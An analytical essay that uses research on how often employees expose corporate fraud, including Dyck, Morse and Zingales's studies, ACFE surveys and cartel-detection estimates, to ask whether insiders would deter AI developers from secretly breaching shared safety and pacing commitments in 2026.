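# How often employees expose corporate wrongdoing, and whether that would deter AI developers from breaking shared safety commitments

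## The question and the commitments at stake

The companies that build the most capable AI systems compete hard, and the heads of several have said publicly that the whole field should slow down or test more thoroughly. A safety pact is a commitment shared by rival AI developers to limit, test, secure or pace their work, whether or not it is legally binding. Each party has a reason to cheat, because breaking the pact in secret can help it gain ground on those that keep it. A common reply is that a cheating developer's own staff would expose it. Researchers have long studied how often employees expose corporate fraud, how long they take, and whether the prospect of exposure deters it. Their findings are the nearest thing to evidence on whether AI developers could rely on insiders, meaning current or former employees or contractors who learn of wrongdoing through their work, to reveal broken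 pacts.

Suppose two AI developers agree that neither will start a training run above a set size until an outside team has tested its latest model. A training run is the computation, often lasting months, in which a model acquires its abilities from data, and the run's size is the amount of computation it uses. If one developer starts such a run before the test and hides it from the other, it has breached the agreement.

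The engineers who launched the run would know about it, as would the managers who approved the computing budget and probably some people at the data centre, but the rival would not. Some of those who know about the run may not know that it is over the limit, or that a limit exists. It is harder to guess who would report it, since each of them has a salary, colleagues and perhaps shares in the company to think about, and some will believe the run is harmless. Timing also matters. Suppose the run takes four months and the developer uses the finished model to speed up its own research. An employee who goes to a newspaper during the run might stop it. Going several months after it ends could still get the company punished, but by then the developer would already have used the model in its research.

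### Three kinds of promise

What the secret run would cost the developer depends on the sort of promise behind the limit.

The weakest sort of commitment is a developer's own published policy, because the developer can rewrite it. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic made the change publicly, so its employees had no secret to reveal. Insiders can protect a policy only against hidden violations, and a developer that finds its policy inconvenient usually has the easier option of amending it.

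A pact between rivals is harder to abandon quietly. Each party holds back because the others do, so a party that drops the rule must either tell the others or deceive them. Much of the penalty for deception would come from the other parties, who could stop holding back too.

Unlike a voluntary commitment, a legal duty lets the state punish violations, and it binds developers that never agreed to anything. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relied on this difference when he called for federal legislation at the end of November 2026, saying, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

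### What developers had promised by December 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wrote that such tools did not yet exist.

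In September, the chief executive published his own plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would also coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He called the embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to admitting them whatever its rivals did. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, that Altman had pledged OpenAI would match that commitment. Both pledges concern access for outside evaluators,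 and neither company promised the other that it would slow down.

Anthropic acted on its pledge within about a month. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. METR had also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would give a worried employee someone to tell without going to the press. But Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers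 could publish, and that the companies choose their own reviewers. It is hard to say whether six people would notice a training run that Anthropic was determined to hide.

Coordination on pace raised competition-law problems almost immediately. Amodei had written that it would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). On 18 September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The plaintiffs treat the executives' public replies to the essay as an unlawful agreement to slow down, but accept that each company may slow down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

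The plaintiffs may well lose, but the legal worry behind the suit is real. The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) reports the view of the law firm Vinson & Elkins that rivals may lawfully test together and share information about threats, but that a pact among them to produce less is close to the core of what antitrust law forbids. US enforcers have been sceptical that safety cooperation needs an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out, however, that the official cybersecurity statement they offer as a model does not necessarily settle how the law treats cooperation on the pace of development. Developers that fear a lawsuit will keep any understanding about pace vague, which leaves employees with very little basis for showing that their company has broken it.

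On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Republic World, in *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, quoted the text, in which the signatories say "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This wording makes the accord closer to six parallel promises than to a bargain. It is still a safety pact in the broad sense, since rivals share a commitment to test and secure their models. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it is not a law and sets up neither a common auditor nor a single method of testing. None of the four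 measures caps a training run, so the developer in the opening example could start its run in March and still comply.

The companies had barely begun to implement the accord by early December. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that they had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and would "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but few people besides insiders would know whether the auditor sees the models that matter.

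In November, ten AI companies and six governments backed another joint commitment, the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, but Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. It was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The French safety group CeSIA said that the text lacked effective enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

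US federal law also placed few duties on developers. A House bill to make security audits compulsory for the most powerful models was still a proposal, though California enacted a law on 9 September on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, The Straits Times reported in *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. The federal government tests models before release, but participation is voluntary. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the testing framework was confidential and that companies did not have to say whether they had taken part. A rival therefore has no sure way of learning that a developer skipped the tests.

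As far as public reporting shows, no pact signed by early December 2026 binds rival developers to limit or pace their training. Axios reported "no new laws, no real enforcement" eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

The closest real counterpart to the opening example is a promise Anthropic made to no one in particular. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research the capabilities of the next one, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, as UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). An outsider could not easily tell a permitted small experiment from the early weeks of a forbidden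 large run, and some employees might struggle to do so too.

Machines may one day do this checking. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines agreements between states. It concludes that rules on data-centre computation could not be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort, largely through special hardware. The paper's assumptions are deliberately pessimistic and include military secrecy, so companies within one country might manage sooner. Until somebody builds such a system, a pact on training would depend heavily on evaluators and employees.

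### When a breach pays

Nobody needs to catch every cheat for a pact to hold. It is enough that cheating looks like a bad bet to a developer thinking about it. Call the gain from a breach that stays hidden until it has done its work the prize, W. Call everything the developer loses on exposure the sanction, S: fines, lost trust, and whatever the other parties do in response. With p as the chance of exposure, a breach pays when

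W > p × S.

If the prize is worth $10 billion and the chance of exposure is one in two, a breach loses money on average when the sanction is above $20 billion. If the chance is one in twenty, the sanction has to exceed $200 billion, which is more than most companies have to lose. These figures are invented, and the calculation is simplified because it assumes the developer keeps the prize even when someone exposes the breach. Early exposure could take away the prize too, and economists' formal models allow for that.

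Much therefore depends on p, and research on corporate fraud offers at least three numbers that a reader could mistake for it. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies that each commit a fraud, 30 of the frauds come to light. Employees are the first to expose 12 of those, and auditors, journalists, regulators and others expose the other 18.

Suppose companies commit 100 frauds, 30 come to light, and employees expose 12 of those 30. The detection share of employees is their part of the detected frauds, 12 out of 30, or 40%. The detection probability is the part of all frauds that comes to light, 30 out of 100, or 30%. A regulator can use the detection share to see where tips come from, but a company can't use it to estimate its risk of exposure, because it leaves out the 70 frauds that nobody found. In this example, a cheating company's risk of being exposed by its employees is 12%, not the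 40% that the detection share might suggest.

The two measures can also move independently. Suppose that 90 of the 100 frauds had come to light and that employees had exposed 36 of them. Their share would still be 40%, but fraud would be much riskier. If auditors improved and caught many frauds before any employee spoke up, the employees' share would fall while fraud got riskier. Shares are much easier to measure, since researchers can count the frauds that surfaced but can only estimate how many did not.

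Neither number includes time, and the developer with the secret training run cares about time a great deal. The exposure rate, written h, is the chance per unit of time that wrongdoing still hidden comes to light. If the rate stays constant, the chance of exposure within a time T is

1 − e^(−hT).

If each of the 100 frauds could come to light only within three and a half years, a rate of 0.1 a year would produce the 30 exposures in the example. At the same rate, the chance that anyone exposes a breach within six months is about 5%. If that breach achieves its purpose in six months, any later exposure comes too late to stop it. If employees account for 40% of exposures at every stage, the chance that an employee exposes it in time is about 2%. For a violation of Anthropic's 14-day wait, the chance that anyone exposes it before the two weeks are up is about 0.4%.

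The rate of 0.1 a year is made up, and a hidden training run might come out far faster than an accounting fraud, or more slowly. Exposure after the work is done can still deter if the sanction is large enough and still hurts a company that already has what it wanted. But employees could expose 40% of detected frauds even if the chance that one speaks up in time is only 2%, and a developer considering a breach would look at that chance.

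## Who uncovers corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), a *Journal of Finance* article by three finance professors, is the standard reference on who exposes corporate fraud. It studied large US companies and concluded that detecting fraud "takes a village". Employees, journalists and industry regulators did much of the detection that law and financial theory assign to investors, auditors and the stock market regulator. The full draft of October 2009 (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) gives the method, detailed figures and individual cases.

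### Finding whoever started it

Dyck and colleagues began with 2,171 securities class actions from 1996 to 2004, which are lawsuits in which shareholders jointly claim that a company misled them. Specialist law firms file these suits almost automatically when bad news lowers a company's share price, so a fraud that mattered to investors would probably lead to a suit once it surfaced.

However, many such suits have no merit. The researchers kept only suits against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501. They then dropped those that judges had dismissed, those that had settled for less than $3 million and a few special types, such as disputes over how banks had allocated shares in new listings, which left 230. They removed another 14 because the company could not have foreseen the trouble when it made its optimistic statements. The remaining 216 are only alleged frauds.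 Directors' insurance does not pay out if a court finds fraud, so companies settle before a verdict and almost never admit wrongdoing. Some of the cases may have been gross negligence or error.

For each case, the researchers searched a news database, which returned about 800 articles. They looked for the person or organisation whose actions first led to the fraud's exposure. A law student and at least one of the researchers coded every case separately. A year later, the researchers coded every case again without looking at the first results.

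Under their rule, Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, because they judged that its reporting had already started the process that brought the fraud to light. Most people remember the whistleblower as Sherron Watkins, the Enron vice president who warned its chairman about the accounts. The first exposure is the most dangerous one for a company with a secret, although a company may survive a suspicious news story if no insider comes forward with details. Share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the event the researchers identified, which suggests that they usually picked the right moment.

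Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, were harder to identify because they have reason to spread bad news about a company but not to put their names to it. Dyck and colleagues reassigned a case to short sellers if bets against the company had risen far above the previous year's level in the three months before exposure. This raised the number of cases attributed to short sellers from 5 to 22 and left the number attributed to employees unchanged.

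The table covers the 152 cases in which someone other than the company's management or board started the exposure. The last column weights each case by the fines and settlements that followed, with a cap on the largest.

| Who started the exposure | Cases | Share of 152 | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
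| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Employees rank first in Dyck and colleagues' percentages, but with only about one case in six. Those percentages leave out 64 cases that management or the board disclosed, mostly after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Dyck and colleagues excluded them because companies also stop many frauds before the public hears of them, so public cases are a poor measure of how well internal controls work. The exclusion is sensible for their purpose, but it raises every other group's share. Employees exposed 26 of all 216 cases, or 12%.

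Weighting by size makes a large difference only for the media, whose share rises to almost a quarter, while the employees' share hardly changes. A reporter gains much more from exposing a famous company than from finding an irregularity at an obscure one.

Few of these groups would notice a hidden training run. Analysts, short sellers, auditors, shareholders, securities lawyers and the SEC exposed 79 of the 152 frauds, but they work largely from accounts and share prices, and a developer can break a promise about training without falsifying its accounts. Excluding those 79 cases raises employees' share to 26 of the remaining 73, or 36%, but only because it removes about half of the exposures. It also overstates the loss, since some of the 79 frauds would have come out another way.

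Competitors and clients together exposed only seven frauds. A party to a safety pact would have a stronger reason to watch its rivals than an ordinary competitor has, but it would still need a way to find out what they were doing internally.

### Tips that leave no trace

A journalist who receives a tip may publish a story without mentioning it. Dyck and colleagues tried to limit this problem by crediting the media only when an article attributed its information to no one else. If the article cited an anonymous employee, they credited the employee. They concede that an employee could still have secretly tipped off whoever appears to have found the fraud, which would make employees look less important than they were.

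Employees may have secretly supplied some of the cases credited to the media, but rough limits can be put on this error. The researchers marked the cases they were most confident about. For the media, these were the 13 of 20 cases in which the article showed that journalists had found the fraud themselves. If employees had supplied the other seven, their share of the 152 cases would rise from 17% to 22%. If they had supplied all 20, it would rise to 30%.

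Employees' true share could be even higher, because some may have secretly tipped off regulators or short sellers. Ted Beatty, a former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, gave information to a short seller, a lawyer and the government, and tried to sell it to a newspaper. He counts as an employee whistleblower because his name became public. If he had been more discreet, the short seller might have received the credit.

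Ten of the 11 frauds that daily newspapers exposed appeared first in the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times*. Dyck and colleagues suggest that only such papers have the credibility to expose fraud, or can afford to lose the advertisers. They add that insiders may take secret tips only to the most prestigious outlets. Employees can deter fraud even when a newspaper gets the credit for exposing it. An executive who worries about a story in the *Journal* may really be worried that an employee will tip off a reporter, so 17% is probably too low a measure of employees' contribution.

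### Money, careers and retaliation

Dyck and colleagues argue that hardly any fraud can happen without several employees knowing. To find out why other people so often expose it first, they tested which characteristics of the ten groups in the table predicted who would expose a given fraud. Groups that could expect a direct financial gain were 23 percentage points more likely to do so, and groups whose careers might benefit were 11.5 points more likely. Groups without inside access were 15 points less likely, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when larger cases were given more weight, which suggests that outsiders are willing to investigate when enough is at stake.

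The best evidence on the effect of financial rewards comes from healthcare. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30% of the money recovered. These qui tam rewards are most relevant where the government is a large customer, as in healthcare. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%), compared with 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14%).

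The researchers considered other explanations for the gap. Rewards might attract false accusations, but the researchers' filters rejected a smaller share of suits as weak in healthcare (13 of 30) than elsewhere (272 of 471). Employees in regulated industries might be more alert to wrongdoing, or healthcare companies might have fewer layers of management, so that more staff can see what executives do. Neither possibility accounted for the gap.

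The difference is statistically significant at the 1% level, but it rests on very few cases. At the rate found in other industries, employees would have exposed two or three of the 17 healthcare frauds, about five fewer than they did. Ordinary staff may also recognise a false medical bill more easily than a false balance sheet, although Dyck and colleagues report that controlling for each fraud's characteristics did not change the result.

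Three settled cases paid rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after delays of five to ten years. The draft lists the same executive beside both $35 million rewards, so only two people may have received all three. An employee who exposed a broken safety pact could not claim this kind of reward unless the developer had also defrauded the government.

In 14 of the 17 cases with a named whistleblower (82%), the person alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. The lawyer for James Bingham, an assistant treasurer at Xerox, said that Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again". Jim Alderson, who won the $70 million in a case against the hospital company Quorum, lost his job and moved to five towns in the next ten years. These are the whistleblowers' own accounts, and the companies might dispute them. But Dyck and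 colleagues point out that people tend to speak up when they expect to gain more than they lose. Those who stayed silent may have had even more to lose.

Many whistleblowers avoided the risk by hiding their names. The draft lists 27 employee cases, one more than its main count, and ten of them (37%) are anonymous, although the figure in its introduction is 45%. The numbers in earlier versions also differ, because the working paper that the National Bureau of Economic Research summarised in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007) covered 230 cases.

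Some whistleblowers had motives that would hardly apply to a broken safety pact. In six of the 17 named cases, Dyck and colleagues thought the person might have wanted to avoid legal liability. Weston Smith, a vice president at HealthSouth, received a 27-month sentence for his part in the fraud he exposed. An engineer who helps break a voluntary pact will usually have committed no crime, so fear of prosecution or hope of leniency would rarely be a reason to report it.

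Outside auditors risk losing a client if they expose its fraud. Half of the 16 auditors that did so lost the client that year or within a few months, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud someone else exposed. The researchers found no significant evidence that the whistleblowing auditors won new clients in return. The reviewers that AI developers choose for themselves may have a similar reason to keep quiet.

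Journalists did better, though the sample included only 17 who had exposed a fraud. Within a year, three of them (18%) had moved to a better job, compared with 10% of similar colleagues, and none of the 17 had moved to a worse one.

Legal protection did not visibly increase the share of frauds that employees exposed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 strengthened employees' protection against dismissal for reporting fraud and required the audit committees of listed companies to accept anonymous complaints. Employees were the first to expose 21 of the 114 externally exposed frauds that ended before the law (18%), and 5 of the 38 that ended afterwards (13%). Dyck and colleagues suggest that protection against dismissal does little for employees whose colleagues shun them, who are no longer promoted or whose employer goes bankrupt.

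This comparison is too weak to show that the law failed. Auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, so the other groups' combined share had to fall, even if employees spoke up as often as before. Weighted by size, employees' share rose from 15% to almost 24%. Five cases are too few to show whether the law failed.

### When the employer is the victim

The best-known regular survey of fraud suggests a larger role for employees. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, collects cases from its members every two years. The latest edition, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases. Internal audit, the next most common method, uncovered 15%.

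Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, so employees' tips uncovered about 24% of the cases. Another 14% of tips were anonymous. If employees sent all of those too, their tips would have uncovered about 30% of cases. The 24% figure is fairly stable, as the figures in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) imply about 22%.

These numbers look more encouraging than 12% or 17%, but they mostly describe a different kind of wrongdoing. ACFE defines occupational fraud as using one's job for personal enrichment by misusing the employer's resources or assets. Of the 2026 cases, 90% involved theft or misuse of assets, 45% involved corruption, and 6% involved false financial statements, the category closest to the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. Some cases involved more than one category. The median loss was $104,000, whereas the median penalty in the 2009 draft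 was $34 million.

In a typical ACFE case, somebody is stealing from the organisation, and a colleague who reports it is helping the employer. Owners or executives committed only 16% of the frauds in the survey. Among those who bypassed the formal hotline, the largest group, 32%, told their direct supervisor. That is reasonable for a false expense claim, but if senior managers have approved a forbidden training run, the supervisor may be carrying out their orders, and the report may go no further.

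Outsiders may never learn of a fraud that the ACFE counts as detected. After a fraud had come to light internally, someone alerted law enforcement in 27% of cases and the media in 1%. An employer can fire a thief and consider the case solved without telling anyone else. Similarly, if an AI developer discovered its own breach of a safety pact and dealt with it privately, its rivals in the pact would not find out.

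The sample may also over-represent frauds uncovered by tips. It contains only cases that a certified examiner investigated, and 73% of the organisations had a hotline when the fraud occurred. Organisations that pay for neither examiners nor hotlines may receive fewer tips. The survey can help an employer decide whether to set up a hotline, but it is a poor guide to how often employees expose wrongdoing by the employer itself.

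### Where "40% of fraud" comes from

Campaigners for AI whistleblowers have nevertheless relied, apparently unknowingly, on an older edition of the same survey. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for lawmakers, Ganz and Koch (2026) call whistleblower protections "extremely effective". They write that in other industries these protections "surface 40% of fraud", compared with 16.5% for internal audits.

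Their footnote cites a 2018 law review article, which attributes nearly 40% of initial detections to employee tips, 16.5% to internal audits and 13.4% to management review, and cites a 2017 newspaper story. The figures come from ACFE's 2016 survey, since the two smaller percentages match its results as summarised in the *ACFE Report* by the accounting firm Meaden & Moore. But the largest figure in that summary, 39.1%, covers tips from customers, vendors and other outsiders as well as employees.

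At some point, a figure for tips from all sources was misreported as a figure for tips from employees. Ganz and Koch then credited legal protection for that result. ACFE found in its 2018 edition that employees provided just over half of all tips. If the same was true in 2016, employees' tips uncovered about 20% of the cases, half the share the guide claims.

*2026 ACFE Fraud Report Insights* (2026), from the accounting firm Brady Ware, makes the same mistake. It states that employee tips detect 43% of cases, but that figure is the share for tips from all sources.

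Even the halved number does not support the claim about protection, because ACFE counted how frauds came to light and did not measure how many tips depended on a whistleblower law. An employee who tells a manager about a colleague's fake invoices may never have heard of such a law.

Better evidence for the guide's purpose comes from large companies that allegedly misled outsiders. Dyck and colleagues (2010) found that employees started 12% of the exposures at such companies, or 17% excluding cases where the company came forward itself. Secret tips to journalists could raise the 17% to as much as 30%. Ganz and Koch also argue that employees of AI developers are much better placed than regulators to notice danger, and that argument does not depend on the 40% figure. Employees at the companies in the 2010 study also knew more than outsiders did, yet someone else usually spoke first.

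## How likely and how soon wrongdoing is exposed

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. Because undetected frauds can't be counted directly, estimating their number requires an event that suddenly makes fraud easier to find at some companies but not others, whether or not those companies are cheating. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came close to being such an event, and the paper bases its estimate on it.

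### The Arthur Andersen experiment

Andersen audited roughly one in five large listed US companies in 2001, including Enron, which acknowledged on 22 October that the SEC was asking about conflicts of interest in its partnerships. By late November the *New York Times* was writing about the damage to Andersen's reputation, and suspicion fell on all of Andersen's clients. They had to find new auditors, who did not want to inherit an existing fraud. Journalists and short sellers looked for similar frauds, and people inside the companies had good reason to check the books again.

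Dyck and colleagues date the extra scrutiny from 30 November 2001 and follow it for 25 months, to the end of 2003. They count only frauds that had begun before the scrutiny did. Nobody expected Andersen to collapse, so the prospect of extra scrutiny can't have discouraged those frauds. They compare 353 companies that Andersen audited in 2001 with 2,404 that it did not, all with assets above $750 million.

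Suppose that fraud was equally common in both groups, and that the scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients. The share of those clients with an exposed fraud would then equal the true share of companies committing fraud. At the other companies, only the frauds that normally come to light would have surfaced. So

detection probability = share of other companies exposed ÷ share of former Andersen clients exposed.

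Auditors, for example, exposed securities frauds at 7 of the 353 former clients (2.0%) and at 14 of the 2,404 other companies (0.6%). Dividing the second unrounded percentage by the first gives 0.29. If the two assumptions hold, auditors normally expose 29% of frauds of the kind they can find.

The researchers repeated the calculation for three other measures of misconduct and report the total number of cases and the ratio for each. The table's counts for the two groups are calculated from those figures.

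| Measure | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities frauds that auditors exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Corrections of past accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Alleged securities frauds of all kinds | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement actions over accounting | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

The frauds in the lower rows are not necessarily easier to expose, because the ratio also rises when extra scrutiny misses frauds and the two groups look more alike. For example, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's because it had not told them that its revenue depended on fixing prices with Christie's. The accounts contained no false entry, so a new auditor could have studied them for months without finding anything. The SEC measure has a similar weakness, because it counts a case only if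 the agency decides to act.

Dyck and colleagues therefore base their best estimate on the two measures that new auditors were most likely to affect: frauds that auditors exposed and corrected accounts. Together these give a detection probability of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. Pooling all four measures gives 0.38.

In an average year between 1998 and early 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that come to light, suggests that about 10% of large companies were committing fraud, with an interval of 7% to 14%. As in the 2010 study, nearly all the exposed cases are allegations that companies settled without a verdict.

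### Was Andersen different?

The ratio would be too low if Andersen's clients cheated more than other companies did, as Andersen's reputation for bad auditing might suggest. A court convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, not faulty auditing, and a higher court unanimously overturned the conviction.

Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000, before the scandal, and found no sign that Andersen's clients were significantly worse. Alleged securities fraud was slightly less common among Andersen's clients (7.0% against 8.5%). But they corrected their accounts more often (16.4% against 13.7%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. If that difference were real, the ratio for corrected accounts would rise from 0.34 to about 0.40, which is still within the confidence interval.

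A placebo test repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention should have faded. If Andersen's clients were simply more prone to fraud, their frauds should still have come out more often than other companies'. The ratios were 0.98 for SEC actions, 1.12 for corrected accounts and 0.63 for securities fraud, and none was statistically distinguishable from 1.

The placebo test also bears on timing. If the extra scrutiny had only sped up exposures that were coming anyway, the former Andersen clients would have had fewer frauds left to expose after 2003, and the ratios would have risen well above 1. They didn't, so Dyck and colleagues conclude that the scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The test is weakest for securities fraud, where a ratio of 0.63 from only 53 cases doesn't rule out a real difference. The result is also slightly at odds with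 the idea that the scrutiny had found everything. If it had, these companies should have had fewer frauds exposed over the next few years, unless most of the later cases were new.

The 0.29 figure for frauds that auditors exposed is fragile for another reason. When the researchers leave out communications and transport companies, it doubles to 0.59 and is no longer statistically significant. The published ratios imply that four of the seven cases at former Andersen clients were in that one sector. For corrected accounts, the ratio stays between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry or region they leave out. The estimate of one third therefore depends mainly on corrected accounts, which are often less serious than fraud.

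### Why one third is a ceiling

Scrutiny certainly did not expose every fraud at the former Andersen clients, so assuming that it did overstates the detection probability. If scrutiny found only 80% of their frauds, the true probability would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26.

It probably missed some. Kohlbeck and colleagues, whom Dyck and colleagues cite, estimated that a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner when they changed audit firm. A partner who had approved the old accounts would not be eager to find fault with them.

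People also tend to find only the frauds they know to look for. Before 2005, researchers did not understand that companies were backdating share options, which means pretending to have granted them on an earlier day when the share price was low. A later study found that at 12% of listed companies, chief executives or directors had received options on the day of the month when the share price was lowest, at some point between 1996 and 2005. Some of those grants fell on that day by chance. An auditor in 2002 who had never heard of backdating would have had little reason to check the dates.

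The 2,404 comparison companies also faced unusual scrutiny. Regulators and auditors became more alert everywhere after Enron and then the accounting scandal at the telecoms company WorldCom. This raised the number of frauds exposed at the comparison companies, which increased the ratio.

Other methods produce a lower figure. Zakolyukina (2018) estimated a model of how chief executives manipulate accounts, and put the chance of detection at 0.06 and the share of chief executives who manipulate at some point at 73%. Her result depends on the model being right about how executives behave, whereas the Andersen result comes from comparing real companies. Even so, the gap between 0.06 and 0.33 is a reason not to treat one third as settled.

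### From a share to a probability

Multiplying the detection probability by employees' share of exposures gives the chance that an employee exposes a fraud. In the 2010 study that share was about one in eight of all 216 frauds, or 12.5%. Hence

0.33 × 0.125 ≈ 0.04.

Out of 100 frauds at large US companies, about 33 come to light, and employees expose about four of those. The estimate of four multiplies the share of frauds that come to light by the share of those that employees expose. Both shares come from large listed companies in overlapping years, so multiplying them is more reasonable than for most pairs of studies.

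But both are uncertain, so the next table shows the result for three values of each. For the detection probability, 0.24 is the bottom of the confidence interval, and 0.47 is the ratio for alleged securities frauds of all kinds, the measure closest to the frauds in the 2010 study.

| Employees' share of exposures | Detection probability 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5%: all 216 frauds | 3% | 4% | 6% |
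| 15%: adding seven doubtful media cases | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| 17%: leaving out companies' own disclosures | 4% | 6% | 8% |

Most of the results are between 4% and 8%. The 17% row would be right if employees had secretly prompted companies' own disclosures as often as they started the other exposures. That is possible, since a board may disclose wrongdoing after an employee complains to it, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

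The figure could be even higher if employees secretly tipped off the media. If they were the source of all 20 media cases, they would account for about 21% of the 216 cases and, with a detection probability of 0.47, would expose 10% of all frauds.

The detection probability, by contrast, is likely to make the estimate too high, because every value in the table comes from a method that tends to overstate detection. At Zakolyukina's value of 0.06, employees would expose fewer than 1% of frauds. An executive who took the Andersen study at face value would put the risk of exposure by employees at about one in 25. If employees rarely tip off others in secret, that figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

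### What cartels add

Cartels are groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. A cartel, like a secret training run, can operate without any false entry in the accounts. But every cartel member holds evidence against the others and may trade it for leniency, whereas a developer that secretly breaks a pact has no accomplice among its rivals.

In the best-known estimate, from *Price Fixing* (1991), Bryant and Eckard put the chance that US federal authorities would indict a price-fixing conspiracy in a given year at no more than 13% to 17%. They used a statistical model to estimate this rate from how long the cartels in a large set of Justice Department cases had lasted. Shorter durations would imply that cartels were being ended at a higher yearly rate.

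Many later writers misread the result. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, quote an article that says "only about 13–17% of cartels in the US are detected". A brief to a US appeals court cited the same research to claim that more than two thirds of conspiracies go undetected. The research supports neither statement, and Harrington admits he misused the estimate himself.

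The durations of exposed cartels don't show what proportion is never caught, because cartels can also collapse on their own when members fall out or the market changes. Suppose that 15% of cartels end each year. The authorities might be catching all of those, so that no cartel ever escapes. Or they might be catching 1% of active cartels a year while about 14% collapse on their own, in which case some 93% would never come to light. The exposed cartels would have lasted equally long on average in both cases. So the durations show only how fast cartels end, and the yearly chance of being caught can be anything from almost zero up to that rate.

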